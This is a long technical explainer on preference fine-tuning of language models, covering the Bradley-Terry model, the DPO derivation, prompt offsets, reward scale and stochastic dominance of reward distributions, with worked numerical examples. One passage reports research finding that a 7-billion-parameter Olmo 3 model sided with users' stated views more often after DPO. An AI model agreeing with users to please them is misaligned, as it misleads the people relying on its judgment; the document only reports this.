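# Pairwise and distributional objectives for preference fine-tuning of language models

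## What are preference fine-tuning, implicit rewards and reward distributions?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent answers, using judgments about which answers are better. These judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The reference model is the model before this stage, and the policy is the model after it. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means anything that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, the actions are responses to a prompt.

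Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, objected that current techniques apply pairwise preferences at the level of single samples and so "do not imply an alignment on the distributional level". A developer may want to know how bad the worst one percent of answers is, or whether some group of users gets consistently poor ones, and comparisons between individual responses do not seem to answer these questions. Whether the objection is right depends on what training does with the comparisons and on which distribution one has in mind.

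### From a comparison to a training loss

A comparison record consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a brief explanation and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and let the professor deal with it. The record doesn't show how much better the chosen response is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the format as simple but lists this as its weakness, since it may hide the intensity of a preference.

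To get numbers out of such records, most methods assume that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the Bradley-Terry model connects rewards to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that, in each comparison, the rater perceives each response's true reward plus a random error and picks the response that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), this gives exactly the logistic formula. With a different error distribution, the same choices would imply different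 reward gaps.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps from here. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the records. They then search for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model π_ref. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text that raters judged, and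 a policy trained on reward alone can end up producing only a few high-scoring responses.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y) / β), a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses y, makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

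For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 2, and β is 1. The unscaled weights are then 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, so Z is about 2.28, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 35 percent and B about 65 percent.

For a real model Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

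r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for two responses to the same prompt. Each reward contains the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability that involves only the policy and the reference model, so training can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, minimises the average over the records of

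−log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. The implicit reward is β log(π / π_ref), though some papers leave out the β. In the two-response case, the implicit rewards are −0.82 for A and 1.18 for B, while the true rewards are 0 and 2. The gap is still 2, but both values are lower by log Z ≈ 0.82. A shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt is called a prompt offset.

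### One DPO loss by hand

The probability of a whole response is a product of many token probabilities, so in practice one works with its logarithm, a large negative number. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that partway through training one record looks like this:

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −38 | +4 | +0.4 |
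| Rejected | −40 | −44 | −4 | −0.4 |

The difference between the implicit rewards is 0.8. The logistic function converts this to a preference probability of 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. Before training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, both log ratios were zero and the loss was log 2 ≈ 0.69. The next gradient step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with a weight of σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31, down from 0.5 at the start, so a record has less influence once the policy ranks its two responses correctly. This weighting seems to matter, since Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

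The loss depends on the policy only through that difference of 0.8. If the policy's log-probabilities had been −45 and −51, the log ratios would have been −3 and −11, and the loss would still have been 0.37, even though the chosen response would have become less likely than it was before training.

### Quantiles and stochastic dominance

Melnyk and colleagues interpret DPO as a softened version of the requirement that, in each record, the chosen response's log ratio be at least as high as the rejected response's. Their alternative applies the requirement to the chosen and rejected responses as whole collections, rather than to each record separately.

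Three chosen responses might have rewards 1, 4 and 6, and three rejected responses rewards 0, 3 and 5. The cumulative distribution of each group gives the share of its rewards at or below a value t. At t = 3, it is one third for the chosen rewards and two thirds for the rejected ones. The quantile function is the reverse. It takes a share p and gives the smallest value at which the cumulative distribution is at least p. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is 4 for the chosen rewards and 3 for the rejected ones.

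One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another when each of its quantiles is at least as high as the same quantile of the other. For two lists of equal length, we can check this by sorting both and comparing them rank by rank. Here 1 is greater than 0, 4 than 3 and 6 than 5, so the chosen rewards dominate. If we lower the 1 to −1, the chosen rewards still have the higher mean (3 against about 2.67), median and maximum, but they no longer dominate, because their lowest value, −1, is less than the other list's lowest value, 0.

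That strictness at the low end makes dominance attractive to anyone concerned with tail risk, the probability and severity of the worst outcomes. But dominance is relative, so rewards of −100 dominate rewards of −101. Sorting also discards which prompt each reward came from. Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), the training method that Melnyk and colleagues propose, compares sorted implicit rewards in this way.

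### Three meanings of "reward distribution"

Melnyk and colleagues sort implicit rewards on logged responses, the fixed texts in a dataset. They compute the log ratio for every chosen and rejected response in a test set of pairs, then plot the quantiles of the two collections. The policy only assigns probabilities to these texts and generates none of its own. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO*, which introduced a method for learning from good or bad labels on single responses, that even for the ideal policy the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x). A collection pooled over many prompts therefore mixes differences in quality with offsets that depend on the prompt.

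Users' experience of a deployed model depends instead on the scores of the responses it generates. Measuring the distribution of these scores requires sampling from the policy and scoring the samples with an external standard. Rafailov and colleagues did this in an experiment where GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier generated the comparisons and also served as the true reward. Every 100 training steps, they evaluated the policy on test prompts and recorded its average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO reached a higher average reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, at every level of divergence. This result covers only the mean reward of the model's outputs, and two policies with equal means can differ greatly in their worst 1% of responses.

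"Reward distribution" can also refer to how the utility of a single response varies across people. A blunt answer might be worth 9 to half its readers and 1 to the other half, while a bland one is worth 5 to everyone, so both average 5. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who build on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, point out that the familiar value curve is a median and that its shape varies between individuals. A record containing only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response doesn't identify the rater.

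A claim about one of these distributions need not hold for another. In the record worked out above, the chosen response gained 4 in log-probability, which raised its implicit reward and multiplied its probability by about 55. But its probability is still only e^(−38), or roughly 3 in 10¹⁷, so the model will practically never produce that exact text. Training on one text does change the probabilities of similar texts, and DPO relies on this, but we need experiments to measure how far the change spreads, because a ranking of logged responses cannot establish it. A claim about outputs also need not hold for people, since every response a model produces may score well with the average reader and still disappoint the same minority each time.

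All three are distributions of numbers, but other work uses "distribution" to mean the probabilities of the texts themselves. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and reinforcement learning as ways of moving a policy toward a target distribution over responses. When the reward depends only on whether a response is correct, the target for reinforcement learning is the model's own distribution restricted to its correct responses. The KL-penalised objective also fits this description, because maximising it amounts to minimising the divergence between π and π*.

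A policy can match its target perfectly and still produce some low-reward responses. In the two-response case, a policy that matches π* gives the worse response 35 percent of the time. A reward distribution also doesn't determine which texts a model writes. If two correct proofs earn the same score, a model that always writes one of them has the same reward distribution as a model that alternates between them.

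### Comparisons in current training pipelines

In 2025 and 2026, preference fine-tuning has typically been one of several training stages. Another is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program tests each answer by running code or comparing it with a known result. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes the two by how answers are judged, with a learned judge in preference tuning and a program in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern training recipe.

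Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, observe that most recent recipes for reasoning models had left out preference tuning because the field thought of it as a way to match human values and tastes. They used it to improve capability instead. The 200,000 preference pairs for their reasoning model include no human judgments. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen responses, a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses, and they assumed that the larger model's response was better. Further supervised training on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the paired responses helped. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics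 competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7 after DPO and to 64.6 after reinforcement learning. On the MATH benchmark, however, the score fell from 94.4 to 92.4 after DPO, then rose to 95.1 after reinforcement learning.

The later reinforcement learning stage uses about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). This last stage therefore lacks the term that ties the policy to a reference model in the derivation of DPO. Even so, the effects of the comparisons can persist. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sided with the user's stated view more than twice as often after DPO, and that this sycophantic agreement remained elevated through reinforcement learning.

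Other developers rely less on comparisons. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes a single pass of DPO after distillation, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each, or just under 18,000 pairs. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers train specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distil more than ten of them into one. The model also judges responses, using only a small set of human annotations.

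Unpaired feedback labels a single response good or bad, with no second response to the same prompt. It is less common in these pipelines, and neither Olmo 3 nor Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe with the same three stages, has a stage for it. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program marks each response right or wrong by itself. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this stage, still learns from comparisons within a prompt, because it samples a group of responses to each prompt and, as *WildTrace* describes, rates each one relative to the rest of its group.

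## What does a set of pairwise comparisons determine about rewards?

With unlimited comparisons from raters who all share one reward function, a developer would learn exactly how often raters prefer one response to the other for every pair in the dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution and treat it as what comparison data encodes, whatever process produced the choices. No amount of comparison data can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same probabilities.

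Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for agents that act over many steps, and the test carries over to language models. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. For instance, a reward that is off by a constant can still be used to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, but not to tell whether the best one is good enough to send.

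### The prompt offset

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. Comparisons therefore determine the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt if raters compared them directly or through a chain of other responses.

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt. If we add any function h(x) that depends only on the prompt to the rewards of all its responses, h(x) cancels in every comparison, just as β log Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO. The best policy also stays the same, because the new rewards multiply the weight of every response to a prompt, and therefore their sum Z(x), by the same factor, exp(h(x) / β). Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and conclude that reward functions that differ only by such an h(x) are interchangeable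 for training a policy.

DPO still produces definite numbers as implicit rewards, so something must choose the offset. Rafailov and colleagues show that it is the requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to one:

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) = 1

This condition depends on the reference model, not on human judgments. In the earlier two-response example, reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gave implicit rewards of −0.82 and 1.18. If the reference model had given each response a probability of 0.5, the same comparisons would have produced rewards of −1.43 and 0.57. The two rewards differ by 2 in both cases, but both are about 0.6 lower in the second case because training started from a different model.

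Suppose two prompts each have a chosen response with reward 1 and a rejected response with reward 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the chosen response 73 percent of the time on both. Subtracting 3 from both rewards on the second prompt leaves this rate unchanged but changes the distribution of rewards across the two prompts.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | Reward after the shift | Preference for chosen |
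|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chosen | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| First | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Second | Chosen | 1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Second | Rejected | 0 | −3 | 0.73 |

The shift lowers the average reward from 0.5 to −1, and some responses now score below −1, which none did before. The same policy is optimal in both cases, and raters would make each choice equally often, so a developer who has only comparisons cannot tell which column is right.

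The offset exists because every comparison stays within one prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons identify utilities only up to a shift, and only among items that similar comparisons connect. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, a rater can compare any two sequences of behaviour, even ones with different starting points, so only a single constant for the whole problem remains unknown. If the rater can also compare behaviour with doing nothing, which earns zero by definition, the comparisons determine that constant too. For language models, comparing across starting points would mean asking the odd question of whether an answer to a tax question is better than an answer to a request for a poem.

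In practice, a reward model does assign some level to each prompt, and developers sometimes rely on it, for example when they filter a training set by keeping the highest-scoring responses across thousands of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this use in *Poolwise* on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. They used each of six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30 percent of responses. The selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This keeps the ranking within every prompt the same, but it replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average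 helpfulness for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The two largest losses came from reward models trained on pairwise preferences alone. That training did not constrain the offsets, yet they evidently carried information about which prompts had better responses. Presumably a network that scores many prompts with the same parameters learns some of this information, but the loss function does not guarantee it. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. For the larger of their two model sizes, the version without the term was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1 percent of pairs against 75.3), but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings about 0.12 points lower. That difference is modest on a scale of 0 to 4,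 though it appeared in every matched pair of training runs.

### Human value with a fixed reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues draw on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀. They model the value that a person gets from a response as σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)), a curve that flattens out for large gains and large losses. Theorem 4.2 states that any reward function can be changed by adding some function h(x) of the prompt alone, so that the Bradley-Terry preferences and the optimal policy stay the same but the distribution of human value changes.

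The two-prompt example illustrates the theorem. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, rewards of 1 and 0 have values of 0.73 and 0.50. After the shift, the responses to the second prompt have values of 0.12 and 0.05. The person is now unhappy with both responses and values them almost equally, but still prefers the better one at the same rate.

The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. If a person's reference point were instead the reward they expect for the prompt, subtracting 3 from every reward would also lower the reference point by 3, leaving r − z₀ and every value unchanged. The same paper's more general definition of human value measures rewards against this kind of expected reward, so the assumption is a real restriction. It fits someone who holds every answer to the same standard of usefulness, but not someone who expects little from a hard question and is content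 with little.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conjecture that the theorem may help explain why KTO's advantage over DPO was larger when humans judged the outputs than when a language model did. The theorem establishes only that comparisons do not determine the distribution of value. A method that uses other data still needs a source for the missing information.

### Where the scale of rewards comes from

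Reward differences also need a unit, and comparisons do not provide one. Suppose that raters are noisier or more careful than the standard formula assumes, and let a temperature T describe how noisy they are:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / T)

Doubling T has the same effect as halving every reward difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that a rater labels correctly 90 percent of the time at T = 1 and 75 percent at T = 2. The choices alone are therefore not enough to distinguish careful raters who see a reward gap of 1 from careless raters who see a gap of 10.

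Every method therefore fixes the unit of reward by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which builds a rater's reward from several weighted components, requires the weights to sum to one and can then estimate the temperature separately. The usual Bradley-Terry model sets the noise to a standard size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions under which its more general model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 1 means only that raters choose the higher-reward response 73 percent of the time.

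Unlike the offset, the scale affects the optimal policy. In the two-response example, an advantage of 2 gave the better response a probability of 65 percent. With an advantage of 1 and the same β, the probability would be about 40 percent. Halving β as well would restore it to 65 percent, so a developer who tunes β by looking at the resulting model can correct for the scale without knowing it. Someone who wants to interpret the rewards themselves has no such correction. If the rewards span five points on medical prompts and one point on cooking prompts, the medical answers may differ more in quality, or the medical raters may be more consistent.

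Pairwise comparisons carry information about the size of a reward gap only because raters make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues compare Bradley-Terry raters with raters who never make mistakes. Flawless raters prefer the better response every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so their choices reveal only the order of the responses. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering the sizes of gaps depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not allow it.

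This dependence is clearer in more flexible models of the rater. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each response its own average reward and standard deviation, so opinions can vary more about some responses than others. They prove that comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the averages, and that multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number changes no preference probability, so the scale is undetermined too. They therefore add two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. These labels determine both the level and the scale, but they are judgments of single responses, not comparisons.

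*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows still more freedom. Raters may pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and they may lean by default toward one of the two responses, perhaps because it is longer. For a pair i and j with observed log-odds ℓ, attention β and candidate rewards v, a default of

η = ℓ − β(v_i − v_j)

reproduces the observed choices exactly. Since this works for any v, any reward function at all fits the data. If we rule out defaults but let attention vary freely from pair to pair, any reward function that ranks the compared responses correctly will fit. More data does not help in either case, and neither does a larger reward model. Few developers would believe in raters quite this erratic, but the result shows how much of the information in a fitted reward comes from assumptions about the people who made the choices.

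### Preferences that no reward function fits

We have assumed so far that a reward function generated the choices, but real choices need not come from one. Suppose that raters prefer A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. No three reward values can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

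Preferences can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73 percent of the time. The ranking is consistent, but in the model a 73 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. The gaps between A and B and between B and C therefore add up to about 2 between A and C, which implies a preference of 88 percent, not 73.

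Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure both kinds of failure with one quantity, the triangle-curl. For any three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the log-odds are reward differences, the sum is zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The sum is 3 × log 2 ≈ 2.08 in the cyclic example and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the consistent one. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples of responses. They prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

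When the triangle-curl isn't zero and the preference probabilities keep some distance from 0 and 1, DPO cannot reach the best loss of an unrestricted predictor, even with a larger network. In the cyclic example, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair. If the three responses are equally common, its average loss is about 0.038 above that of the best unrestricted predictor, close to the upper bound of 0.040 that the triangle-curl implies. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work, so the size of this gap for actual human preferences is still unknown.

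Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence between the raters' preference probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. In the example with three preferences of 73 percent, if the developer collects all three pairs equally often, the fitted gap between A and C is about 1.37, and the fitted probabilities are 66 percent for the two neighbouring pairs and 80 percent for A over C. If it almost never collects the pair A and C, the gap is close to 2 and the predicted preference for A over C is 88 percent. The raters are the same in both cases, so the learned reward partly reflects which pairs the developer chose to collect. When the Bradley-Terry model holds and data is unlimited, this choice does not change the fitted probabilities for the pairs that the data covers.

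Both of those fits rank the three responses correctly, so a measure based only on order, such as how often DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, would show no loss. The error is entirely in the sizes of the gaps, and any statement about spread depends on those sizes. A synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows the same pattern. They trained one model on choices that followed Bradley-Terry and another on choices that violated it but had the same best-fitting reward. With about 131,000 comparisons, both models came close to that reward. The first model's predicted preference probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the second's by 6.6.

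Developers can sometimes ensure that a reward function exists. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one process writes the chosen responses and another independently writes the rejected ones, the Bradley-Terry model holds automatically, and the reward is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two processes produce a given response. The preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning model looks much like this design, with chosen responses from a large model and rejected ones from a small model. If so, the fitted reward measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to generate a given text. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition fails when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one.

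Everything above applies to raters who share one set of preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that when raters' preferences differ, anonymous choices reveal only the aggregate preference for each pair. An even split may therefore come from two opposed camps or from identical raters who are each undecided.

### Which statements survive the prompt offset?

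Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model does hold, and measure rewards in its standard unit. Some statements about distributions then keep their truth value whatever h(x) one adds, because they use only differences within a prompt:

- The share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward, and the average gap between the two. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, proposes both as measures of how well a model agrees with a set of comparisons.
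- The whole distribution of those gaps across prompts, including its worst one percent.
- The range, the variance and the distances between quantiles of the rewards for a single prompt.
- First-order stochastic dominance of one policy's rewards over another's on a single prompt.
- The difference in average reward between two policies that answer the same prompts, since h(x) contributes equally to both averages.

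Other statements can change from true to false, because they place responses to different prompts on a common scale:

- The share of responses that fall below a fixed reward, such as −1.
- The minimum, any quantile, or the average of the worst one percent of rewards pooled over prompts. In the two-prompt example, the minimum falls from 0 to −3.
- The variance of pooled rewards, which rises from 0.25 to 2.5 in the same example.
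- Which prompts receive the worst responses, and which responses belong to the top 30 percent overall.
- First-order stochastic dominance between pooled rewards, in general. Suppose that the chosen responses to two prompts have rewards of 0 and 2, and the rejected ones 1 and 0. The pooled chosen rewards dominate. Subtract 3 from both rewards on the first prompt, and the chosen rewards become −3 and 2 against −2 and 0, so the lowest reward now belongs to a chosen response and the dominance is gone.

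## If a model gets every comparison right, are its reward distributions also ordered?

If a model ranks every pair correctly, the pooled chosen rewards stochastically dominate the pooled rejected ones. Melnyk and colleagues claim that pairwise training does not order whole reward distributions, but whether this is right depends on how many pairs the model ranks correctly.

Take a dataset of n pairs, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in pair i. Suppose uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i. For any threshold t, if uᵢ ≤ t then vᵢ ≤ t, so at least as many rejected rewards as chosen rewards are at or below t. The cumulative distribution of the chosen rewards is therefore never above that of the rejected rewards. This means every quantile of the chosen rewards is at least as high as the same quantile of the rejected rewards, so the chosen rewards dominate.

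Prompt offsets cannot undo this kind of dominance. An offset adds the same constant to uᵢ and vᵢ, so their order stays the same and the proof still works. The converse also holds when each pair has its own prompt. If the chosen response has the lower reward in any pair, subtracting a large enough constant from both rewards in that pair makes its chosen reward the lowest in the whole dataset, so the chosen rewards no longer dominate. Ranking every pair correctly is then equivalent to dominance under every choice of offsets, and so is a stronger requirement than dominance under one particular choice.

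### Dominance when most pairs are in the wrong order

Dominance does not imply that the pairs are in the right order, and having most pairs in the right order does not imply dominance. Two datasets with three prompts each illustrate this:

| Dataset | Chosen rewards, by prompt | Rejected rewards, by prompt | Pairs ranked correctly | Chosen rewards, sorted | Rejected rewards, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
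| A | 5, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 4 | 1 of 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 4 |
| B | 1, 3, −10 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 of 3 | −10, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 4 |

In dataset A, the chosen response has the higher reward only on the first prompt. But when the chosen and rejected rewards are each sorted, the chosen reward is higher at every rank, so the chosen rewards dominate. With 1,000 prompts, the chosen rewards can dominate even if the model ranks 999 of the pairs wrongly. This happens when the rewards alternate as they do in dataset A, the highest chosen reward is paired with the lowest rejected one, and every other chosen reward is paired with the rejected reward just above it.

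A theorem usually credited to Volker Strassen describes what dominance guarantees about pairs. In the version stated by Müller and Wiesel (2026) in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, one distribution dominates another exactly when their values can be paired, without changing either distribution, so that the value from the dominating distribution is at least as high in every pair. *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) calls the theorem's usual name misleading, because Strassen's paper mentions this application only briefly and does not state the condition explicitly. For ordinary numbers, *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) gives a simple proof that pairs equal quantiles. For two lists of the same length, this is the rank-by-rank matching used above.

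For dataset A, the theorem's pairing matches 1 with 0, 3 with 2, and 5 with 4. But the 1 belongs to a response to the second prompt and the 0 to a response to the first. The theorem guarantees that some pairing orders every pair correctly, but not that the pairing in the data does.

Müller and Wiesel also state that the chosen rewards dominate exactly when the average of every increasing function of reward is at least as high for the chosen responses as for the rejected ones. Anyone who prefers more reward to less, and who will receive a random draw from one of the two pools, should therefore pick the pool of chosen responses. This criterion is sensible for choosing between lotteries, but it doesn't help a user who asked the second question in dataset A.

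### When the model ranks only most pairs correctly

In dataset B, the chosen response has the higher reward on two of the three prompts. But the chosen rewards have a mean of −2 and a minimum of −10, while the rejected rewards have a mean of 2 and a minimum of 0. The rejected rewards are higher at every rank, so they dominate the chosen rewards. If we swap the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000-prompt example, the model ranks 999 pairs correctly and the rejected rewards still dominate. We therefore can't infer which distribution dominates from any accuracy below 100 percent.

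Accuracy does still give a bound. Suppose that the model ranks a share ε of the pairs wrongly. In the proof above, at most that share of pairs can have a chosen reward at or below t and a rejected reward above it. The cumulative distribution of the chosen rewards can therefore exceed that of the rejected rewards by at most ε, which for quantiles means

Q_chosen(p) ≥ Q_rejected(p − ε) for every p above ε

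If a model ranks 99 percent of pairs correctly, the median chosen reward is at least as high as the 49th percentile of the rejected rewards. But the bound does not cover the worst 1 percent of chosen rewards, which could be arbitrarily low and matter most for tail risk.

The average DPO loss is more informative than accuracy because it grows with the size of an error. If the chosen response's reward is lower than the rejected one's by a shortfall s, the pair adds log(1 + e^s), which is more than s, to the total loss. The average shortfall, counting correctly ranked pairs as zero, is therefore below the average loss.

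The average DPO loss also limits how badly dominance can fail. Müller and Wiesel measure the violation as the average amount by which the sorted rejected rewards exceed the sorted chosen ones, counting the other ranks as zero. They show that this equals the smallest average shortfall that any pairing can achieve. The violation is therefore at most the average shortfall in the dataset's own pairs, which is at most the average DPO loss. For dataset B, the violation is (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4, the average shortfall in the actual pairs is about 4.67, and the average loss is about 4.88.

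A low average loss thus rules out large violations of dominance on the training pairs, but ruling out small ones as well would require a tiny loss. Each pair that the model ranks wrongly adds at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore notes in a proof that an average loss below log 2 / n guarantees that all n pairs are in the right order. For the roughly 60,000 pairs that Melnyk and colleagues used in their main experiment, this threshold is about 0.00001.

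### Errors that come from disagreement between raters

A model's chosen rewards can still dominate its rejected rewards when it ranks some comparisons wrongly. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, and 73 choose the better one. A model that assigns exactly these rewards gets 27 comparisons wrong. The chosen pool contains 73 ones and 27 zeros, and the rejected pool contains 27 ones and 73 zeros, so the chosen rewards still dominate.

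Wills and colleagues show that the maximum share of comparisons a model can rank correctly by implicit reward equals the average share of raters in the majority. If 73 percent of raters agree on every pair, no model can be right on more than 73 percent of new comparisons. A model that reaches the maximum ranks essentially every pair as the majority does. With many comparisons, its chosen rewards then dominate its rejected rewards, because the calculation with 100 raters applies to each pair and averaging over pairs preserves the result, so dominance can fail only when the model's ranking differs from the majority's.

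Wills and colleagues also show that a model's gap from the maximum is at most √(2 × excess loss), where the excess loss is the average loss minus the lowest any predictor could achieve. An excess of 0.01 still allows a gap of 14 percentage points, so a model with nearly the best possible loss could contradict the majority on quite a few pairs, mostly ones where the raters were almost evenly split.

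### How many comparisons do trained models get right?

The best-known measurement is from 2024. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, counted how often a model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On most common preference datasets, tuned models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO scored below 60 percent. On one dataset with several human ratings per pair, four such models scored 40 to 42 percent, or 53 to 54 percent after an adjustment for length. (Longer texts have lower probabilities, and chosen responses are often longer.)

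Chen and colleagues also calculated what a perfectly optimized model would score, given its reference model and the share of raters who preferred each response. This score depends on β, but for three of the four models its median over several values of β was 97 to 99 percent. To find out where the gap came from, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO. In a Pythia run, the loss kept falling, but when validation loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

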